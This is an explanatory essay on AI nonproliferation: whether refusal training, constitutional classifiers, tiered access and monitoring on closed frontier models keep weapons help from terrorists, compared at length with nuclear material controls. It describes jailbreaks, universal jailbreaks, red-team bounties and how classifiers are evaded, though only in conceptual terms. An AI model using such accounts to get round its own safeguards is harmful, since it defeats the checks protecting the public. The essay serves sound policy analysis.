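# Whether safeguards on closed frontier AI models keep weapons-relevant capabilities from terrorists

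## What is being claimed when AI safeguards are called a nonproliferation measure?

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop weapons, and the materials and know-how for making them, from spreading into more hands. The term comes from nuclear policy, and governments also use it for chemical and biological weapons. In the past few years, some national security strategists have applied it to safeguards on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can explain virology to a medical student or find a flaw in a company's software may also be able to help someone who wants to start an epidemic or shut down a hospital's computers. The companies that run frontier models train them to refuse such help, filter their inputs and outputs, and watch for users who seek it.

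People who call AI safeguards a nonproliferation measure are mostly worried about terrorism. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier developers, and the government institutes that assess AI risks in Britain and the United States, now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Some frontier AI laws use the same thresholds, as Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Terrorists already use AI in lesser ways. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses it in combat and day-to-day operations.

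### The strategy and its three levers

The clearest statement of the idea is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the strategy as deterrence between states, nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and other non-state actors, and competitiveness, which includes military adoption of AI and domestic chip manufacturing.

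"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everybody if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is complete, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking the data centres. A state that expects this has reason not to make the attempt. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and keeping the arrangement stable requires some of the same measures: clear rules of escalation, some transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres far enough from cities that an attack on one does not start a wider war.

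MAIM does not work against terrorist groups, because it relies on threatening to sabotage an AI project, such as a training run or a building full of chips, and terrorists have no such project. They get AI the way everyone else does, by opening an account with a provider or downloading a model. The strategy therefore needs a separate part for them, and it offers three measures.

Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping smugglers from delivering them to the wrong people. Governments would track shipments and inventories, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Information security means guarding a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without permission. AI security, which is at issue here, means having developers build technical measures into their AI systems to detect and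 prevent malicious use.

The proposed model for AI security is DNA order screening, in which a company that makes DNA to customers' specifications checks each order for sequences from known pathogens and refuses the dangerous ones. AI safeguards would likewise have a private supplier do the checking at the point of sale, and would leave the many honest customers mostly undisturbed. Screening AI requests is harder, however. A company can compare a DNA sequence with a list, but a request to a language model can take any form, and the same question may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The DNA company also withholds a physical product, whereas an AI provider withholds an explanation, which the customer may be able to get elsewhere.

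These measures depend on one another. Controls on chips and weights keep the model itself from people who should not have it, and AI security limits what outsiders can get from a model they may lawfully use. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, people can run the model without the filters and monitors on the developer's own servers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states could agree on this part of the strategy even while they compete, since all of them have an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists. Kyle Chan makes much the same case in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. Official statements show signs of this shared interest. According to China's account of the September 2026 summit in Washington, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi Jinping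 told Donald Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said days earlier that Washington wanted a shared view of "common threats". Trump himself, however, ruled out negotiating limits on AI development. The two countries so far have no common rule, and a safeguard binds only the provider that applies it.

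### The terms

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer, so users can reach it only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Casper says in the Harvard Gazette that open-weight models are hard to safeguard, whereas the developer of a closed model controls every point of access and can stack several layers of protection. With all of those layers in use, he thinks it is "not particularly hard" to make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so. He expects the first very large AI-enabled attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

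A safeguard is any measure a provider takes to try to stop harmful use of its model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, describes five practices: filtering the training data, further training to shape the model's behaviour, monitoring, control over who gets access, and evaluation before release. Evaluation doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but developers use it to judge how dangerous a model could be, and so which protections it needs and on what terms to release it.

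A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, so the user does not need a new one for each question.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than they would with their other resources, usually the internet. It differs from the amount of dangerous text a model produces, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that repeats a textbook gives very little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

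A non-state actor is a person or group acting outside any government, and terrorists are those who use violence for political, religious or ideological ends. The category ranges from a lone teenager to an organisation that holds territory and pays its members. Much of the technical work covers only the less capable actors. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) deals with a "novice", defined as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A group that has recruited a microbiologist falls outside that definition, and safeguards that stop a novice may do little to stop it.

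### Denial, delay and the cost of trying

Weapons-relevant capabilities are abilities of a model that would materially help someone plan, acquire, make or use a weapon. When people say that safeguards keep these capabilities from terrorists, they may mean that terrorists will never get them, will get them later, or will have to work harder and run more risk of arrest. Much of the disagreement over AI nonproliferation comes from treating these very different claims as one.

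Denial is the most ambitious claim. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts the danger but thinks this is the wrong goal. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are the most advanced this year, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice make a known pathogen. Frontier policies can concentrate on a few enormous projects, because the cost of training the very best model keeps rising. But once one developer has reached a fixed level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says it is often only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster will run on a high-end gaming chip. Help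 with weapons is a fixed level of ability, since a terrorist doesn't need next year's model if this year's is good enough. Nuclear weapons were easier to control in this respect because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner herself favours a form of delay. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she supports limited measures that lengthen it, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. On this view, a safeguard that will be useless in two years can still be worth having if somebody uses that time to prepare defences. She suspects that many people who talk of nonproliferation mean this when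 pressed. She concedes that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short for any defence to be ready.

The most modest claim is that safeguards make an attack slower, dearer and riskier for the attacker. Clymer and Weinbaum's paper, from researchers at Redwood Research, the training programme MATS and the UK AI Security Institute, gives it a mathematical form. For any state of affairs, the yearly risk is

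R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time attackers are willing to put in, and *p(t)* the chance that an attempt lasting a time *t* succeeds. The developer estimates R for a world without the AI model, then for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the model adds. A third estimate, for the model with no safeguards, shows how much work the safeguards are doing.

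The safeguards act on *p(t)*. If an attacker needs *r* answers and could put *Q* questions a week to an unprotected model, the attacker reaches a given chance of success after *r/Q* weeks. With safeguards, reaching the same chance takes *r/Q + E(r)* weeks, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading them. In an invented example, an attacker needs 100 answers and can get ten a week, and evasion adds 20 weeks. The chance of success that the attacker would have had in week 10 then comes in week 30, so attackers who would have persisted for ten weeks but not for thirty never reach it. The safeguards can therefore be breakable and still work, provided they add enough delay that attackers give up first.

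A universal jailbreak is the obvious threat to such a scheme, because *E(r)* can fall almost to zero once the jailbreak circulates. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that risk passed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would give a developer time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so the three months should not be taken as a measurement. They also concede that the argument is difficult to make where an attacker would need only a few answers, or where the harm could follow too quickly for the developer to respond.

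Their formula also leaves out the prospect of arrest, which might deter people from trying at all, because it fixes the number of attempts in advance and counts a banned account as lost time. Yet their list of safeguards includes human review of the worst cases and reports to the authorities, which some advocates consider the most important part. David Stiefel, a biosecurity director, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models is encouraging because the company detected and disrupted the cases it describes, and passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Detection can help even when a model has failed to refuse, since the provider can still report the person whose questions it answered. But a misuse report like Anthropic's cannot show how many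 people the company missed, and without that number nobody can work out an attacker's chance of being caught.

### What would have to be true

Each version of the claim rests on the same three conditions, though it asks more or less of them.

How well a safeguard has to hold depends on its aim. For denial, it must hold against practically everyone, including patient and skilled people, for as long as the capability is dangerous. For delay, it must hold until an equivalent becomes available elsewhere. If the aim is only to make the work harder, the safeguard can fail fairly often, so long as getting past it takes more time than the model's help would save. For detection, the provider must notice the attempt, recognise it for what it is and be able to connect it to a person before the attack.

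The claim also requires that there be no equal substitute for the guarded models. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for non-state actors seeking out the least restrictive system in either the United States or China. If they can do this freely, the public is only as well protected as the safeguards on the worst-guarded model that is good enough for the job, however well the leading companies guard theirs. Denial fails if even one such model is available anywhere, and delay lasts only until one appears. Safeguards can still raise costs after that if the substitute is weaker or takes money and skill to run. Detection is weakened most, because no provider is watching when a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

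For safeguards to prevent an attack, the help they withhold must also have been enough to turn a failure into a success, or a small attack into a large one. Refusing to give a chemist instructions the chemist already knows prevents nothing, and neither does refusing someone who would have failed anyway because they lacked a laboratory or the manual skill. How often the help would matter depends on much besides the model. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, argues that AI-assisted biological design is most dangerous in combination with weak laboratory oversight, access to materials across borders and the spread of practical know-how online. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the unprotected model would give meaningful help, and leaves it to the developer's own evaluations to confirm this.

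Safeguards on closed models do little to keep weapons-relevant capabilities from terrorists unless the safeguards hold, no equally capable open-weight model is available, and language models help substantially with the hard parts of making a weapon. The sections below take these conditions in turn, using jailbreak tests and records of detected misuse to assess the first, comparisons of open and closed models for the second, and trials with human participants for the third.

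## How far does the comparison with fissile material hold?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, and they want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Chips and uranium are physical objects that can be locked up, whereas the safeguards on a closed model restrict how people use a model that already exists. Unless model use resembles uranium in the ways that made nuclear controls work, the success of those controls is no reason to expect the safeguards to succeed.

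### Why governments can keep track of uranium and plutonium

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning certain isotopes of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Plutonium occurs naturally only in traces. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and another plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) explains. Terrorists have no such plants, so they would have to steal or buy the material.

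Fissile material is also worth counting because only one party can hold a given kilogram at a time. If a thief takes a kilogram, the plant is a kilogram short, and that kilogram can't be used in more than one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, counts in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 per cent, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures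 for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large.

Material accounting is a kind of stocktaking. The operator of a plant measures its stock, records everything that arrives and leaves, and some months later measures again. The gap between the books and the second measurement is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here *PB* is the stock at the beginning, *X* what came in, *Y* what went out and *PE* the stock at the end. If the plant handles only whole items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. With powders and liquids, some error is unavoidable. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1 per cent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If such a plant handled 800 kilograms between stocktakings, the standard deviation would be 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity.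 An insider who took a little at a time might hide the theft within that error. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, surveillance and environmental samples. How often they check depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components, which ranges from days for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium.

Nuclear policy calls these checks safeguards, but uses the word differently. IAEA safeguards detect that a state has diverted material; they don't physically stop anybody. They bear on terrorism indirectly. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded* cites an argument by an earlier analyst, Miller, that strict international detection goals help keep each country's own accounting tight enough to deter thieves.

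The IAEA set up a separate record of thefts and smuggling, the *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, in 1995, and 145 states report to it voluntarily. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), they reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 per cent of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, medicine and materials testing. These sources are unevenly protected. NEI Magazine counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of them during authorised transport, and in most of the transport cases nobody has recovered the material.

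The record for weapons-usable material is much better. Most seizures involved grams, and the last that involved kilograms was in 1994. In 2024 states reported three cases of probable trafficking or malicious use. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the IAEA's 2025 fact sheet, none involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and authorities seized all the material. Such a database can't prove that the controls work, because nobody knows how many sales succeeded. But it can exist only because owners notice when material is missing and police can recover it.

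### What is different about a model

A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A reprocessing plant can check for theft by measuring whether any nuclear material is unaccounted for, but the same check at an AI company would find nothing missing. The company might still notice an intruder in its network. Once the model is stolen, further copies cost next to nothing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts the nuclear comparison as a way of thinking about catastrophic risk but makes an exception here, because fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once the weights are out.

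Nuclear material has peaceful uses too, but an inspector can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, which is a good indication of how close it is to being usable in a bomb. There's no such measurement for a model's abilities. Skill at finding out why an experiment failed is useful to both a vaccine researcher and someone growing a pathogen, and a provider that removed it would take it from both. Arms control has run into trouble before when permitted and forbidden versions looked alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Hickey's conclusion, from a study of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, that rules for AI will be hard to verify without better technical means of telling permitted systems from restricted ones.

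Leaks of uranium and of model weights also differ in whether anyone can repair them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left behind badly guarded enriched uranium, and the United States started the Nunn–Lugar programme to help contain the danger. This was possible because most of the uranium was still in known places. Nobody can do the same for weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this. They call such weights "irreversibly proliferated" and at that point compare them with a published bioweapon "cookbook" rather than with uranium. They propose an international agreement never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

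In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, since both depend on hardware that governments can restrict. They call the analogy imperfect but encouraging. However, they find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, which lets a person with moderate skill in machine learning skip the expensive training. The comparison therefore works better for training a model than for what happens to it afterwards, which refusals, filters and monitoring are supposed to control.

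Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the comparison holds even for making AI models. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and expect better algorithms to reduce the need for the best chips. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. If they are right, this is the most damaging objection to AI nonproliferation, because safeguards work only while there is no equally capable substitute for the guarded models.

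Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. That is true for armies and economies, but the argument is weaker for terrorists. Helping them with a weapon takes a fixed level of ability, in Toner's sense, which is closer to the nuclear case than Horowitz and Kahn allow.

### Supplying the service and keeping the material

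The comparison seems stronger if a closed model is likened to a nuclear power station rather than a lump of uranium. Users get answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers, much as a power station's customers get electricity while the fuel stays on site. The provider can log what each user asks, limit how much they ask and cut them off. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding know-your-customer checks, in which the provider verifies who its users are. New anonymous accounts would get a restricted service and verified virologists a fuller one, while anyone who tried a jailbreak would lose access until they passed the identity check again. The ability to cut off access gives an AI provider more control than a uranium exporter, who cannot disable a shipment after it arrives.

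The logs also restore a form of accounting. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for the removal of material in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A user who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions is doing something similar, and the provider has a record of it, unlike a company that has lost control of its weights. But nobody has worked out how many answers, on which subjects, would equal a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so somebody has to judge each case.

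The comparison is also weak because a model's answer may contain exactly what the user wanted, whereas the electricity from a reactor contains no plutonium. Closing the user's account prevents further answers, but the user can still keep or share the earlier ones. This matters most when an attacker needs only a few answers, a case that Clymer and colleagues also found difficult.

### What one failure costs

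A thief who steals one kilogram of plutonium has an eighth of what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, and must risk arrest repeatedly to collect the rest. Under the lower threshold proposed by the Natural Resources Defense Council, one kilogram would already be a significant quantity. Either way, the theft benefits one group, the owner may notice the loss, and the police have something to look for.

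A working jailbreak can spread much further than fissile material, because it is only text and whoever finds it can share it with any number of people. But it works only on the provider's servers, so once the provider knows of it, one repair can block everyone who has it. The lasting damage is whatever they learned in the meantime. The provider has to find out about the jailbreak first, though, and an attacker with serious plans has strong reason to keep it secret.

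Once someone has downloaded a model, the provider can no longer fix the safeguards on that copy. Guarding the developer's copy more closely after a leak doesn't help either, because the leaked copy can be duplicated for anyone who wants it.

A leaked model probably does less to bring any one group close to a weapon than the loss of a significant quantity of fissile material would. Fissile material is usually the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to get, so a group with enough of it has solved its main problem. A group with a capable model has advice but still needs materials, equipment and skilled people. However, many more groups can use a leaked model, and it remains available indefinitely.

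### Why some scholars keep the analogy

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, concedes most of these differences and adds some political ones. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states led in nuclear technology, and no event has yet produced agreement about the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did about those of nuclear weapons. She still defends the analogy, because much of its usefulness doesn't depend on close similarity. It gives people a language for strategic problems, shows what has failed before, and makes drastic proposals respectable enough to discuss.

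One failure in her review, the Baruch Plan, bears directly on safeguards. Under the plan, which the United States put to the United Nations after the Second World War, countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Boudreaux, one of the scholars she covers, concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On his account, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only once each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping the weapons out of other hands. If AI follows the same course, Chinese and American companies will have common safeguards only when both governments see an advantage in them, however good the technical case.

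In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the Harvard law professor responds to people who say that openness made software safer and will do the same for AI. He says that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving the technology to every country. That is a fair answer to the claim that openness always helps, but it doesn't show that withholding AI would succeed.

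Horowitz and Kahn's main worry is that nuclear language leads people to expect more control than anyone can deliver, and takes time away from standards bodies and sector regulators that could do some good. Hatz's defence only partly answers this. A scholar can discard the parts of an analogy that don't fit, but a minister who hears the word "nonproliferation" may well think models can be locked away like fissile material. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what controls can achieve. Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls give countries time before competitors catch up, and say the question is how to use it. Toner says much the same of her adaptation buffer.

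### Secrets and biological supplies

Model weights are more like secret information than like uranium, because weights and secrets can leak while their owner still has them. Hatz recounts Grace's study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried before the war to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret and had limited success at best. During the war, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, infers that even an AI project as well protected as that one would leak its key ideas and that its rivals would stay close behind. If secrecy is the right comparison, we should expect safeguards to delay terrorists' access but eventually fail, and the failure to be permanent.

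The spies in that story worked for a superpower, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it implausible to keep the most capable states out of AI companies, and they don't propose to try. They aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak the weights on principle. Secrecy could last much longer against these people, unless someone with an equally capable model publishes it. A closed model also differs from most secrets because its developer sells the public access to query it.

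Biological supplies resemble an AI company's service even more closely. Pathogens reproduce, so a thief needs only a little, and weighing the remaining stock would not reveal much. Those who control dangerous biological materials therefore focus more on the customer. They ask who wants the material and why, and DNA companies can screen their orders. If AI safeguards work similarly, we would expect them to stop careless and poorly connected people, cause some inconvenience to honest researchers, and fail against anyone who finds a supplier that doesn't check. An attacker who has talked a model into helping still has to obtain the materials, so the next barrier could go there. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that as AI makes expert know-how easier to get, governments and companies should watch the remaining physical chokepoints more closely, including orders for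 DNA.

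## How do refusals, classifiers and restricted access work?

The provider of a closed model can check both what users request and who they are. Suppose someone with an ordinary Anthropic account asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, for help growing a dangerous virus. A classifier, a separate and smaller model that looks for dangerous requests, first checks the question. If the question gets through, Fable may still decline, because Anthropic has trained it to refuse such requests. If Fable starts to answer, a classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop it partway. An ordinary account does not give access to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic offers only to organisations it has vetted.

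A blocked request may still get an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and blocked cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both models have their own safeguards, so the person asking about the virus may get a second refusal, or whatever help Opus will give. Fable's classifiers therefore withhold only the help that Fable could give beyond what Opus is capable of.

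### Refusal training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and at that stage it will continue a dangerous passage as readily as a harmless one. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, partly on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Later, people or other models score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. High scores go to refusals of requests for a weapon and to helpful answers to harmless requests, such as one for a recipe.

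Safety training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but this is less dependable than a fixed rule. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023). First, the model is also trained to follow instructions, and some requests bring the two aims into conflict. Second, the first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than anyone can write refusals for, so when a request takes an unfamiliar form, the model may know how to answer it but fail to refuse.

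Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the training data tries to keep the model from learning it. Anthropic relies on this remaining knowledge when it measures how dangerous a model is. For Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte questioned both the standard model and a "helpful-only" version. Further training can also undo refusal training, so Anthropic filters the data that customers submit to adapt a model to their own work, and tests the adapted model afterwards.

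In February 2026, Anthropic still relied mainly on refusal training for its weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. It supplemented this training with a usage policy and ways for users to report dangerous answers, and reserved real-time classifiers for stronger models. It considered the catastrophic risk from the weaker models low because they were less capable.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

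*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. A language model uses the rules to generate many example requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples. To cover a new danger, the company writes new rules and repeats the process, as it did for chemistry in the paper.

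The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers blocked about 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests (NeuronFeed, *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*). It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent, a large expense for a company that serves millions of people.

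Anthropic had also invited 183 outside researchers to attack the system. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But according to NeuronFeed, they attacked a prototype, which Anthropic then changed to make it practical. The low refusal rate comes from the later version, so the two results describe different versions of the system. Participants in a later bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses, did find a universal jailbreak.

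The early classifiers examined the model's answers in isolation. This was a weakness because a paragraph of laboratory advice can look harmless without the question it answers. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Doing this thoroughly for every exchange would take a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages. A linear probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, monitors every exchange using very little compute. Anything suspicious goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

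The new system refuses 0.05 per cent of requests in real traffic. Its computing overhead is 3.5 per cent of the old system's 23.7 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent, which fits the figure of roughly 1 per cent in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. An overhead this small is no longer much of a reason for a large provider to go without classifiers.

Even when a classifier refuses very few conversations, most of its refusals affect people who mean no harm, because attackers are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a service handles ten million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people planning an attack. A classifier that refuses 0.05 per cent of conversations refuses 5,000. Even if it catches all 100 of the attackers' conversations, the other 4,900 refusals, or 98 per cent, affect harmless users.

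Fable's classifiers interrupt users much more often than the research figures would suggest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That isn't directly comparable with the research figure of 0.05 per cent of requests, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers also cover more subjects, including cyber attacks and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). But it does show that users can be interrupted more often when a company is worried enough to block a whole subject.

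A high block rate against a known jailbreak technique is weak evidence that a classifier will stop techniques the provider hasn't seen. Within weeks of the launch of Anthropic's new models, a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to put export controls on them, and they became unavailable for a time. When the models returned, the company said that a new classifier stopped that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

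### When the stronger safeguards switch on

Developers reserve their strongest safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability they have defined in advance. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology and chemistry. A model at this level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether they were dangerous.

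Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. It gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some also with a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. All the plans had critical failures. The company still applied the stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It has since required them for every model of similar or greater general ability, without repeating the trial each time. This seems sensible, because trials with human participants are slow, and waiting for proof that a model is dangerous would leave people free to use it in the meantime.

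By September 2026 Anthropic had two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 is more relevant to most terrorist groups, which have few scientists and would struggle to make even a known weapon. CB-2 matters for states and for groups that already have some expertise.

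The developer chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, recommends that Anthropic develop new tests for CB-2 with third parties, use more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, before either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 came out. A mistake in this process would matter more than an occasional harmful request getting through, because it could leave an entire model with weaker protection than it needs.

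Other companies have adopted related frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and earlier warning levels, and in August 2025 Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached a warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. Meta committed in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework not to release a model with a "high" level of risk until it had reduced that risk. xAI's August 2025 risk framework describes filters that reject certain requests about biological and chemical weapons. These three documents set out what the companies intend to do and are not evidence that the safeguards hold.

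A Chinese technical standard from 2024 for generative AI services called for models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Most of its risk categories concern political content, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights, so a provider could pass without a good biology classifier. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, and any filter on its own service does not cover copies that others run.

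### One model for the public and another for vetted users

Classifiers that block whole subjects would make a model useless to the vaccine researchers and network defenders who have the most to gain from it. Anthropic addresses this problem with the split between Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test of the abilities at stake, in which Mythos wrote a working attack on an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

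At first Anthropic gave Mythos mainly to organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Their number grew from about 50 to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). By November 2026 security teams and life scientists could apply for access through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

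Users approved for one subject may not get access to others. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes a plan to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers while leaving the cyber safeguards on. Anthropic can also give customers a powerful model's results without giving them general access to the model. Any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can have Mythos scan its code for weaknesses through Anthropic's Claude Security product, even if it hasn't joined the cyber programme.

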